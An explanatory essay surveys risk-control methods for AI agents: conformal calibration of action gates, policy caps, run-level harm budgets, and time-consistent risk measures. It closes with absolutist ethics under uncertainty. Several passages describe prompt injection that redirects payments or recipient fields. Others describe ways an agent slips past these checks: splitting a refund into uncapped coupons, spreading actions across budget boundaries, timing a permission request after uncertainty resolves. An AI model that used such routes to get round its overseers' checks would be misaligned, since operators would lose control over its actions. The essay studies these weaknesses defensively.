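The added 1 stands for the next step, whose label nobody knows yet. The proof assumes that the 999 examples and the next step are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. Suppose someone knew all 1,000 labels and set the highest threshold at which at most 10 of these steps were both harmful and executed. That threshold would be the same whichever step came last, so the probability that the last step was both harmful and executed would be at most 1%. The actual rule counts the unknown step as a harmful execution, so its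 threshold is never higher than this one. Lowering the threshold cannot increase the number of harmful steps executed, so the 1% limit also holds for the actual rule.

That last point does not hold if refusing a step can itself do harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when harm can rise as the rule becomes stricter, the expected harm can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever target is set.

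When the guarantee holds, the threshold is only slightly stricter than necessary. If the examples are independent, the scores have no ties and there are enough harmful steps to reach the target, expected harm is at most 2/(n + 1) below the target, or 0.2 percentage points with 999 examples. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on any valid rule of this kind.

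### What a 1% target guarantees

The guarantee that Feng and colleagues prove limits the average share of all proposed steps that are both harmful and executed. This is weaker than their claim that a 1% target ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 steps and the phone executes 200 of them, including 100 that are harmful. The agent meets a 1% target because harmful executions make up 1% of the proposed steps, even though half of the executed steps are harmful.

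A limit on harm among executed steps would rule this out, but the method cannot enforce such a limit directly. If a higher threshold raises the number of executed steps from 200 to 2,000 and the number of harmful ones from 100 to 110, the harmful share falls from 50% to 5.5%. A lower, stricter threshold can therefore produce a higher harmful share, so the proof does not hold for this kind of limit.

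The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the average is also taken over the calibration examples. An unlucky sample can therefore give a threshold that is too high. With 999 examples, a 1% target and no ties, the true rate of harmful execution exceeds 1% in about 46% of calibrations and exceeds 1.5% in about 7%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) also uses a stricter version, which keeps the true rate within the target with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The table shows how many harmful executions each version allows at a 1% target.

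| Calibration examples | Allowed on average | Allowed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | no threshold qualifies | no threshold qualifies |
| 99 | 0 | no threshold qualifies |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 4 |

### CORA's results

Feng and colleagues trained the Guardian on 1,588 examples and tested CORA on 300 phone tasks of their own. Half of the tasks are harmless, and the rest are split equally among harmful requests, hidden instructions and harmless requests that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. They compared CORA with four agents that had no gate. They also tested AutoGLM, the agent that CORA builds on, with three simpler gates: a safety prompt, a keyword filter and a second model acting as a critic. The table gives the results on the harmful half.

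| Agent and gate | Harmful and executed, share of all steps | Steps executed | Harmful share of executed steps, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.40% | 37.5% | 0.34% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.84% | 43.3% | 0.58% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.6% | 11.82% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.4% | 6.42% |
| AutoGLM with safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.5% | 7.51% |
| AutoGLM with keyword filter | 24.37% | 47.5% | 22.59% |
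| AutoGLM with critic | 4.30% | 46.5% | 7.97% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.8% | 5.34% |

CORA executed many more steps than the others, but executed harmful steps made up a larger share of its steps than they did with AutoGLM alone. Feng and colleagues call the third column "goal achievement", but their formula only counts executed steps, whether or not the agent finished the task. Executing more steps is not clearly an advantage in tasks written to provoke harm.

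Some of the numbers also don't fit their definitions. The harmful share of executed steps cannot be lower than the harmful share of all steps, yet it is lower for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the keyword filter. A filter that only blocks steps could raise AutoGLM's harm from 3.58% to 24.37% only if the agent had proposed different steps. The comparison between gates is therefore weak evidence.

On 20 ordinary tasks from AndroidWorld, a separate test of competence, CORA completed 8, AutoGLM 6 and GPT-5 11. The two-task difference between CORA and AutoGLM could easily be chance. CORA seldom interrupted harmless work in the researchers' own tasks, where the Diagnostician handled 0.42% of steps. It raised far more false alarms on MobileRisk, a public benchmark, where it caught 76% of the risky cases but wrongly flagged 54% of the safe ones. The critic caught 29% of the risky cases and wrongly flagged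 10% of the safe ones.

A test on 1,075 held-out examples gives more direct evidence about calibration. With a target of 5%, the method chose a threshold of 0.952, which allowed 90% of steps to run, including harmful steps that made up 2.42% of all steps. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would have allowed 89%, with 1.86% harmful. Calibration made little difference to performance here, but it gives a reason for choosing one threshold over another.

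Calibration can also compensate for a worse score. CORA normally keeps the user's original goal separate from any text on the screen. Without that separation, calibration lowered the threshold to 0.378, and harm was 4.19%, which was still within the target.

When the researchers tested the Diagnostician, however, the 0.952 threshold gave 5.67% harm, above the target. The share of executed steps had risen to 93%, so the Diagnostician probably released some steps that the Guardian had stopped. The guarantee covers only the Guardian's decisions.

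### Keeping a new policy close to a safe one

Developers who have a policy with acceptable harm may want to replace it with one that earns more reward but has an unknown level of harm. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. An action's likelihood ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. The method caps this ratio at a number β and rescales the results to add up to 1:

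capped probability is proportional to min(new probability, β × safe probability)

Suppose action A never does harm, B does harm 1% of the time and C does harm 20% of the time.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Capped, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 3.1% |
| Capped, β = 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.6% |
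| Capped, β = 4 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 7.2% |
| New | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 12.3% |

A 5% limit permits a cap of 2 but not a cap of 4. In practice nobody knows the harm rates, so the method estimates them from actions recorded under the safe policy. An action that is four times as likely under the capped policy counts four times. As in conformal risk control, the estimate includes one unseen case, which is assumed to cause the greatest possible harm. The search starts near the safe policy and raises the cap until the estimate exceeds the limit.

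Raising the cap doesn't always increase harm, so the original proof does not apply. Prinster and colleagues prove a slightly weaker guarantee:

expected harm ≤ limit + max(limit, B − limit) × instability

Here B is the greatest possible harm, and instability is the average relative change in the cap when a different example replaces one of the recorded ones. With a limit of 5%, a B of 1 and an instability of 2%, the bound is 6.9%. The exact weights take too much computation to calculate, so the experiments used approximations.

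A related method from the same paper filters doubtful claims out of answers to medical questions and controls the share of false claims among those that remain. Like the share of harm among executed steps, this share can rise or fall as the filter becomes stricter. The method stayed within every limit tested and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

In another experiment, a small language model designed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With caps somewhat above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than it did without one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Harm in this test is a wasted trial, so avoiding harm saves effort. An agent whose harmful steps are shortcuts to its goal may not benefit this way.

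The method also cannot permit new kinds of action, because an action that the safe policy never takes has a safe probability of zero, and no cap allows the new policy to take it. The theory excludes this case by requiring both policies to give nonzero probability to the same actions.

### Quantiles as worst cases over a prediction set

Conformal methods can also produce a prediction set, a list of possible situations that includes the real one with a stated probability. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such a set to choose an action. This is a quantile rule, because the aim is to find the action with the highest utility that can be guaranteed with, for example, 95% probability.

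Suppose an agent is about to send a confidential file to "Alex", who could be one of three people.

| Action | Utility if colleague (85%) | Utility if client (11%) | Utility if stranger (4%) | Guaranteed with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file | 10 | 6 | −1,000 | 6 |
| Send a summary | 5 | 5 | −10 | 5 |
| Ask the user | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The colleague and the client together have a probability of 96%. For these two people, the worst outcomes of the three actions are 6, 5 and 3, and sending the file has the best of these. The quantile rule also selects sending the file. The summary has the best average, 4.4, and asking the user has the best worst case over all three people.

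The two approaches agree in general if the set is well chosen. By Simeone's result on quantiles, an action's guaranteed utility is its worst-case utility after excluding its worst situations, up to a total probability of 5%. The right set consists of the situations that remain after this exclusion for the best action under the quantile rule. No other action can have a better worst case within this set, because its guaranteed utility would then be higher than the best action's.

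With real data, conformal methods guarantee 95% coverage only on average over cases. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the equivalence still holds if the agent maximises its average guaranteed utility. The best prediction sets then have more than 95% coverage in some cases and less in others, depending on what gains the most utility. This can concentrate the failures in a few actions.

### Guarantees for each action

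An average over actions can hide failures, just as an average over easy and hard cases can. For example, an agent might open a page in 900 of 1,000 decisions and make a payment in the other 100. If it misses its promised utility in 2% of the page openings and 30% of the payments, its overall miss rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% limit.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the limit to hold separately for every action a:

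P(utility ≥ promised utility, given that the agent chooses a) ≥ 95%

The method fits one threshold per action, all at the same time. Calibrating each action separately on its own past cases is not enough, because a new threshold changes the prediction sets and therefore the cases in which the agent chooses that action. The method repeats the fit for every possible answer to the new case and keeps the answers that fall inside the resulting set. The agent then takes the action whose worst outcome over that set is best.

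The researchers tested this on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions. At the 5% level, theirs was the only method to meet the limit for every action. It chose quarantine in 2.72% of cases, while the other methods never did. It also made fewer critical errors. Its prediction sets were only slightly larger, averaging 3.373 diagnoses compared with 3.252 for Kiyani and colleagues' method. Both averages are high for four possible diagnoses, so the sets usually included most of them.

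The theory does little to rule out overcaution for rare actions. Zhu and colleagues prove that coverage exceeds 95% by at most k / ((n + 1)p), where k is the number of actions, n is the number of examples and p is the probability of the action. With four actions, 2,000 examples and a probability of 2.72%, this margin is 7.3 percentage points, so the bound doesn't exclude even 100% coverage.

The problem is simpler when the groups are fixed in advance. Rahman and colleagues study agents that issue structured commands, such as an email with separate fields for the recipient and the text. An attacker may plant text on a web page to make the agent change a field. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or a bank account, make up about 12% of fields. If every violation is in one of these fields, an overall limit of 1% allows violations in up to about 8% of them (1%/0.12).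 In one test, a gate with a single threshold had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, well within its 10% limit, but let through every attack on these fields.

The paper proposes, as a remedy, a separate threshold for each role a field can have. It compares the gates by replaying recorded runs of six language models.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when the gate rejects flagged commands | Tasks completed when it restores trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
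|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate thresholds stopped every attack in this comparison, but the agents completed less than a third as many tasks when the gate rejected commands outright.

### Rare and severe harms

Guaranteeing a limit for one type of field requires enough calibration data for that type. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration examples of fields containing credentials, such as passwords, for any one model and split of the data. They wanted a 1% limit on violations in these fields, but the lowest limit they could certify averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk fields. They saw no credential violations, but the pooled guarantee is weak for credentials alone.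 If credentials were 5% of the pool, a 1% limit on the pool would allow violations in up to 20% of credential fields.

With a yes-or-no label, a misplaced calendar entry also counts the same as an emptied bank account. Conformal risk control can use the size of the harm instead, if the harm has a known maximum B, which replaces the added 1 in the formula. If a step can lose up to $10,000 and the target is an average loss of $10, the method needs at least 999 examples, even if none of them records a loss. If a step can lose up to $1 million, the same target requires at least 99,999 examples.

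The severity of a possible error can matter a great deal when deciding which actions a gate should allow. In tests of the agent system *CASEL* (2026), ranking actions by the probability of an error multiplied by its severity halved the average severity-weighted loss from executed actions, compared with ranking by probability alone.

### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when an app changes its layout or people start using the agent for new tasks. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If a fixed threshold has a 1% rate of harmful execution under the old distribution and the distance is 0.1, the rate can rise to 11% under the new one.

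If developers know what has changed, they can reweight the examples. If banking apps make up 5% of the calibration examples but 20% of actual use, each banking example counts four times. CORA includes a version of this, based on how often people use each app. It corrects for a different mix of apps, but not for a banking app that has become more dangerous.

Fresh labelled examples can restore the guarantee, but sometimes the gate then blocks or changes many harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues simulated attackers who no longer left the exact value they wanted in readable text, which made the team's own detector worse than guessing. With a threshold set before the change, a rival method had an average violation rate of 4.8% and a maximum of 60%, when the limit was 2%. After the team recalibrated its own method for the new attacks, violations averaged 0.04%, but the gate blocked or changed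 84% of harmless fields.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that a simple rule-based gate also missed 52.9% of the actions it should have caught in an outside dataset, even though no attacker was adapting to it. An attacker who can test the gate is harder to stop, because they will look for harmful actions with low scores.

Calibration steps from the same task may also resemble each other. A thousand steps from 50 tasks then carry less information than a thousand from separate tasks, so n is larger than the effective sample size. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task in the same part of their data. This prevents near-copies of calibration steps from appearing in the test set, but it doesn't make the steps within a task independent.

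### When the labels are wrong

Calibration controls only the harm that labellers record. If they miss 30% of harmful executions at random, a recorded rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.4%. If the labellers and the Guardian overlook the same kind of harm, the record will not reveal it. The same problem arises when a language model is tested with the cost model used to train it.

Labelling harmless steps as harmful makes the gate too strict. With 999 examples and a 1% target, the threshold depends on the ten lowest-scoring examples labelled harmful. Ten low-scoring harmless steps mislabelled as harmful are enough to lower it, even if the other 989 labels are correct.

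Feng and colleagues validated an automated judge against human labels and used it to measure harm in their tests. For two of the three kinds of harm, the judge is told to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient, which makes undercounting more likely. For harmful requests, the judge looks for a harmful intention in the agent's written reasoning, so it could miss an agent that acts without stating one.

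Labeling each step separately can also make a long task look safer than it is. If every 100-step run contains one harmful step, the harm rate per step is only 1%. *G-CARB* (2026) avoids this dilution by measuring harm over the whole run.

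## AI agents that act many times: a harm budget for the whole run

An AI agent can meet a limit on every action and still be likely to do harm at some point in a run. If each of 1,000 independent actions has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

After 100 such actions the chance is about 10%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%. A limit on the risk of each action therefore limits the risk of the whole run only if the number of actions is also limited. Moral prohibitions that judge one act at a time face a similar problem.

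### Dividing an allowance among the steps

One remedy is to decide how much risk the whole run may carry and divide it among the actions. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). For example, limiting each of 1,000 actions to a 0.001% risk keeps the risk for the whole run within 1%.

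The shares can be unequal, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), as long as they add up to no more than the total. Suppose an agent has a total risk allowance of 1% for nine look-ups, each with a risk of 0.01%, and one payment with a risk of 0.5%. Equal shares of 0.1% would block the payment, even though the ten risks add up to only 0.59%. Giving the payment a larger share would allow the agent to take all ten actions.

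The union bound is exact if no two harms can happen in the same run, as *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out. As in the earlier example of ten steps, it overestimates the chance of harm only slightly when the harms are independent and unlikely, but greatly when they occur together. If all 1,000 actions do harm when a shared customer record is wrong, and none does when it is right, the rule is a thousand times stricter than necessary.

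Part of the excess comes from counting the same failure repeatedly. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), a method based on the union bound penalises a vehicle for every time step it spends outside the safe area, while an exact method penalises the run once. If 1% of runs leave the safe area and each stays outside for 20 steps, the union bound gives a risk of 20%. The excess grows with the number of time steps, according to *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023). Checking the same movement more often can therefore make the rule stricter even though the movement is no more dangerous.

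### Charging each action to a budget

An agent usually chooses its actions as it goes along, so nobody can divide the allowance in advance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a program that charges each action to a budget when the agent proposes it. The idea comes from insurance. The charge, or toll, is the risk that the action adds:

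toll = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safe default

The safe default is a version of the same action that commits the agent to less, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. A negative toll counts as zero, so the agent cannot add to its budget by reducing risk.

Calculating each action's toll exactly would take too long, so the program uses an upper bound. If the bound is within the remaining budget, the program executes the action and subtracts the bound from the budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a human. The table follows an agent that starts with a budget of 100.

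| Proposed action | Upper bound on toll | Result | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an address | 30 | executed | 70 |
| Delete a table | 80 | recorded as a proposal | 70 |
| Send an invoice | 50 | executed | 20 |
| Pay a refund | 25 | drafted for approval | 20 |

The order matters. If the agent had proposed the deletion first, the program would have executed it and then refused the other three.

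Chen proves that if all the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the true tolls of the executed actions add up to no more than the starting budget. This follows because the program keeps the sum of the executed actions' bounds within the budget, and each true toll is at most its bound when the bounds are correct. The actions do not have to be independent.

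This guarantee limits added risk but not actual losses. If the risk measure is the average, an added risk of 10 could mean a 1% chance of losing 1,000.

Most of the difficulty lies in finding valid bounds, which have to hold for every action the program evaluates, including actions the agent chooses because the program refused earlier ones. Ordinary conformal calibration does not generally ensure this, because the agent's reactions to refusals break exchangeability. The safe default must also be fixed beforehand, or the operator could pick a risky default to make the toll look small. Calculating the tolls also requires assuming a particular policy for the rest of the run.

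The contract must also define which actions share a budget, for example all payments by one company to one customer within a month. Chen calls this unit the underwriting boundary. An agent may avoid some of the charges by spreading its actions over several boundaries.

Chen explains why the tolls can make losses above some sizes more likely than they would be without them. Suppose the risk measure is the average, the safe default does no harm and the budget is 6. The program blocks an action that loses 8 for certain, but permits one with a 5% chance of losing 100, which loses 5 on average. If the agent switches to the second action, its chance of losing more than 8 rises from zero to 5%. In other cases no safer substitute exists, and the agent stops working.

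### Budgets in tests

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a program that limits actual losses. The program sets aside a reserve for each action, and the loss that the action adds may exceed this reserve only with a small probability. If these probabilities add up to at most 5%, then by the union bound, total losses stay within total reserves with probability at least 95%. If 100 actions share the 5% equally, each reserve has to cover the 99.95% quantile of the loss its action adds.

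Such reserves can be large. Chen recorded 360 runs in which three language models worked on a database, and replayed them with different budgets.

| Budget | Average loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | 153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | 227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | 947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | 948 | 53% |

Without the program, the average loss was between 988 and 1,226, depending on the model. Deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400, so the budget mostly determined whether deletions were allowed at all. In a live test, wrongly deleting a table caused a loss of only 1,350, but the program would have refused the deletion even with a budget of 2,000. The program also doesn't return unused reserves during the run. In 30 live runs with a budget of 500, it prevented every loss, as expected, because the harmful actions needed reserves of more than 5,700.

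Chen also found a loophole. A refund of $500 needed a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 stopped it. But the program charged nothing for coupons of up to $50, and ten of them paid out the same $500. The revised contract bases the reserve on E, the total paid within the boundary:

reserve = 1.5 × max(0, E − 50)

The first coupon now adds nothing to the harm total and each of the other nine adds 75, which again makes 675. With a budget of 500, the agent could still issue seven coupons before the program blocked the eighth. The revised program therefore calculates the harm of a whole bundle before executing any of it, which requires recognising that the coupons belong together.

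*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses one budget for the whole run. Its program samples several possible results of the next step, scores the harm in each, and takes a weighted average of the worst scores. It allows the step if this average, the tail risk, is within the remaining budget. After the step, it subtracts the harm of the actual result from the budget, rather than the tail risk.

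That difference would matter if the costs were actual losses. A step that loses 400 with probability 0.1% has a 95% tail average of 8. If the budget were 10 and losses were subtracted only when they happened, an agent could attempt the step 1,000 times, with a 63% chance of losing 400 along the way. Subtracting 8 before each step would allow only one. Pan and colleagues' costs are risk scores, so a dangerous step can use up budget even if nothing goes wrong.

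In tests with GPT-5.2 against attackers who inject instructions into the agent's input, direct attacks on the program succeeded in 48% of cases. The figure rose to 78% with an average in place of the tail risk, and to 81% without the budget. When there were no attacks, the agent completed between 92% and 95% of tasks in all three versions. With no defence at all, however, attacks succeeded in only 70% of cases, so something besides the missing part must have made the two weakened versions worse. The comparison is therefore poor evidence of how much the tail risk or the budget contributes.

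### Harm from a combination of steps

A harm budget is of little use if the program counts a harmful step as harmless. *G-CARB* gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Each step may look harmless by itself, but together they leak the field. The harm estimate for a step could include the leak if the model that produces it took the earlier steps into account. G-CARB instead calibrates its gate on whole runs.

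The researchers first list the events that count as harm, such as private data leaving the organisation or an injected instruction leading to a payment. A simple formula gives each proposed action a score from 0 to 1, and the gate stops the run before the first action that scores above a threshold. They replay recorded runs at each threshold and count those in which a listed event happens before the stop. They set the threshold by the same conformal calibration as CORA, but count harmful runs instead of harmful steps. If past and future runs are exchangeable, the average probability that a listed event happens in a future run is within the limit, however the steps within a run depend on each other.

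The researchers recorded 984 runs by each of two 14-billion-parameter language models. They split the runs at random into equal halves for calibration and testing, 200 times. The table compares G-CARB with a gate that limits the share of harmful steps, each with a 5% limit.

| Result | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs without a gate | 13.3% | 22.5% |
| Harmful runs with a limit on steps | 13.3% | 15.4% |
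| Share of harmful steps under that limit | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Harmful runs with G-CARB | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Runs that G-CARB stopped | 52% | 99% |

The per-step limit did not reduce the number of harmful runs with Qwen2.5, even though harmful steps stayed well below 5%. G-CARB met its limit for both models, but with Qwen3 it did so by stopping almost everything.

G-CARB calculates the score only from earlier records that have a visible link to the proposed action, such as a shared identifier or copied text. On the recorded runs, this did no better than choosing the same number of records at random. Qwen2.5 completed 17% of its tasks when the gate used random records, compared with 44% without a gate.

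The choice of records mattered more in an artificial test with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs. Every version of the gate stopped all the leaks. A version that used only the current action also stopped two-thirds of the harmless runs, one that used the whole history stopped a third, and G-CARB stopped none.

An impossibility result shows why a gate needs a history that helps it distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose a share p of runs would end in a harmful email and the rest in a harmless one, but all the runs produce the same scores. The gate can't distinguish the two kinds of email, so it must let both through with the same probability q. The probability of harm is p × q, so a limit of α requires q ≤ α/p. If p is 20% and the limit is 5%, the gate can let at most 25% of emails through, so it must stop at least 75% of the harmless ones.

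G-CARB's links also depend on exact matches. In another artificial test, removing both the labels that connected records and the exact copied text let every leak through. An agent that paraphrases private data might leak it in the same way. The limit applies to each run separately, so total risk still grows with the number of runs.

### Plans that pass later but not at the start

A rule for a whole run can give contradictory results if the program recalculates the risk as the run proceeds. Majumdar and Pavone describe a two-stage plan that exceeds a limit on the tail average when assessed at the start, but meets the limit when reassessed in any state the first stage could lead to.

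The plan in the table behaves this way. The first stage is a coin toss, and each result leads to three equally likely amounts of harm. The tail average covers the worst two-thirds of outcomes, and the limit is 20.

| When the program calculates | Possible harm | Average | Tail average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After heads | 30, 10, 10 | 16.7 | 20 | 30 |
| After tails | 40, 0, 0 | 13.3 | 20 | 40 |
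| At the start | all six | 15 | 22.5 | 40 |

After the toss, the tail average is the average of the two worst outcomes out of three, which is 20 whatever the result. At the start, it is the average of the four worst out of six: (40 + 30 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 22.5. The program refuses the plan at the start but permits it after either result, so an agent could get permission by waiting until after the toss to ask.

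The contradiction arises because the worst two-thirds of all outcomes include every outcome that can follow heads but only one that can follow tails, while the later calculations use two outcomes that can follow heads and two that can follow tails.

Averages and worst cases don't have this problem. The average at the start, 15, is the average of the two later averages, and the worst case at the start, 40, is the larger of the two later worst cases. A program can therefore calculate both backwards from the end, one stage at a time. The general requirement, called time consistency, is that if one plan is no riskier than another in every later state, it must be no riskier now.

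### The cost of calculating stage by stage

Majumdar and Pavone recommend building a consistent measure one stage at a time. The program applies the tail average to the last stage, treats the results as the harms of the stage before, and repeats this back to the first stage. Majumdar and Pavone concede that the final number is harder to interpret than a tail average for the whole run.

A stage-by-stage rule can also be much stricter than a whole-run rule. Suppose an action does harm of 1 only if two successive events both happen, each with probability 5%. The probability of harm is 0.25%, so the 95% tail average for the whole run is 0.0025 × 1 / 0.05 = 0.05. The stage-by-stage calculation begins with the state after the first event. Harm then has a probability of 5%, which accounts for all of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the tail average is 1. The probability of reaching that state from the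 start is also 5%, so the tail average at the start is again 1. With a limit of 0.1, the whole-run rule permits the action and the stage-by-stage rule refuses it.

The 95% tail average can inflate a probability by a factor of 20. Applied separately at each of two stages, it can inflate it by a factor of 400, so a harm with a 0.25% probability can count as certain. If a harm of 1 occurs only after three successive 5% events, the tail average for the whole run is 0.0025, but the stage-by-stage figure is still 1. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), the stage-by-stage measure ranks a certain loss of 4 as better than an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

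The same gap can arise with quantiles. If each of the two events had a probability of 6%, the 95% quantile of harm would be 0 when calculated for the whole run and 1 when calculated stage by stage.

*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) points out that the stage-by-stage measure isn't always stricter. In the coin-toss plan, both later states have a tail average of 20, so the stage-by-stage figure at the start is also 20. The program therefore permits the plan, even though its tail average over the whole run is 22.5.

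The result also depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. If a single event with probability 0.25% caused the harm of 1, the stage-by-stage figure would be 0.05 instead of 1, although the final distribution of harm would be the same. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that few measures avoid this. If a time-consistent measure depends only on the final distribution and gives some weight to every possible harm, it must have the entropic form:

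ρ(X) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γX)]

This formula approaches the average as γ approaches 0 and the worst case as γ grows without bound. These two limits are the only coherent measures in the family. The theorem extends an earlier result to runs with as few as two stages and assumes that new randomness can enter at every stage.

With γ = 5, the entropic risk of the harm that needs two 5% events is 0.063, whether calculated for the whole run or stage by stage. Because the two calculations agree, Chen uses this family of measures for the tolls, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adopts it too. However, doubling the harm can much more than double the measure. In the example, raising the harm from 1 to 2 raises the entropic risk from 0.063 to 0.81. Changing the unit from dollars to cents can therefore change which actions pass, unless someone adjusts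 γ too.

A program can instead keep the tail average for the whole run and adjust which outcomes it averages at later steps. In the coin-toss plan, it would average all three outcomes after heads and only the worst one after tails. This gives the correct figure for a fixed plan, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a common method of using this approach to choose a plan can miss the best one, however fine the calculation.

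A safer method uses Royset's formula for the tail average. For the coin-toss plan, this is the minimum over c of c + E[max(0, X − c)] / (2/3), reached at c = 10. Once the program fixes c, it only has to calculate an average, which it can do stage by stage. The plan then scores 10 + (20/3) / (2/3) = 20 after heads and 10 + (30/3) / (2/3) = 25 after tails. These scores average 22.5, the plan's tail average before the toss, so they cannot both be within the limit of 20. If harm builds up over several steps, the program must also keep track of the total so far. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes a method that does this.

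## The skier case: absolute prohibitions when facts are uncertain

A harm budget allows some risk up to a limit, but an absolute moral prohibition seems to allow none. If killing innocent people is absolutely forbidden, nobody may kill one even to save a thousand others. That is clear enough when people know the facts, but they often have to act without knowing whether they are about to do something forbidden.

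Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, described a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save the ten only by shooting the skier dead. The bystander accepts a theory that permits killing an attacker to defend others but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, even one who endangers others by accident. The bystander does not know whether the skier is trying to kill the ten people or has not noticed them. The difficulty is deciding how likely the skier's innocence must be before the theory forbids the shot.

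In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) notes that many absolutists would permit the shot even if the skier were innocent. He therefore relies more on the case of criminal trials, because few people dispute the prohibition on punishing the innocent. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit.

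### Policies for a possible violation

Let p be the probability, on the bystander's evidence, that the skier is innocent. Huemer considers three policies for an absolutist: forbid the act at any p above zero, forbid it only when p is 100%, or forbid it above some threshold in between. Huemer himself suggests weighing p against the good at stake. If a violation that is certain has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W.

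The table applies these policies to the skier, using a threshold of 5% and giving the killing of an innocent person the same weight as failing to save 100 people. It is also based on the assumption that saving ten lives justifies the shot wherever an absolutist policy leaves the decision to consequences.

| Policy | p = 0.1% | p = 4% | p = 30% | p = 99% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid any risk | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |
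| Forbid only certain violations | permit | permit | permit | permit | forbid |
| Threshold of 5% | permit | permit | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| Weigh, 10 lives at stake | permit | permit | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| Weigh, 200 lives at stake | permit | permit | permit | permit | permit |

A rule that forbids any risk of violating a duty is a worst-case limit, and it forbids far too much. Huemer points out that almost any action has some probability of breaking a promise one has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make almost every action wrong. Forbidding only actions that are certain to violate a duty forbids too little. Almost nothing is completely certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply, and a judge could punish someone who was 99% likely to be innocent if the results were good enough.

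A threshold avoids both extremes but looks arbitrary, because it is hard to see why the maximum acceptable risk should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith raise this objection in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016), as do others.

Weighing gives sensible answers when ten lives are at stake, but it isn't absolutist. With 200 lives at stake, it permits shooting a skier whom the bystander knows to be innocent.

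Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to innocent people, not harm foreseen as a side effect. This is a version of the doctrine of double effect. It isn't enough to defend the policy of forbidding any risk, because the bystander intends to kill the skier and doesn't know whether the skier is innocent. It may help more in the case of a pilot who attacks a military target, since the pilot can be fairly sure of not intending to kill civilians.

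The doctrine could be restricted to killers who specifically aim to harm someone innocent. Huemer objects that this would excuse a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering, since the plan would work just as well if everyone in the city were a soldier. If the doctrine instead condemns intentionally killing people who are probably innocent, someone has to decide how probable their innocence must be for the prohibition to apply.

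### Two permitted shots, one forbidden pair

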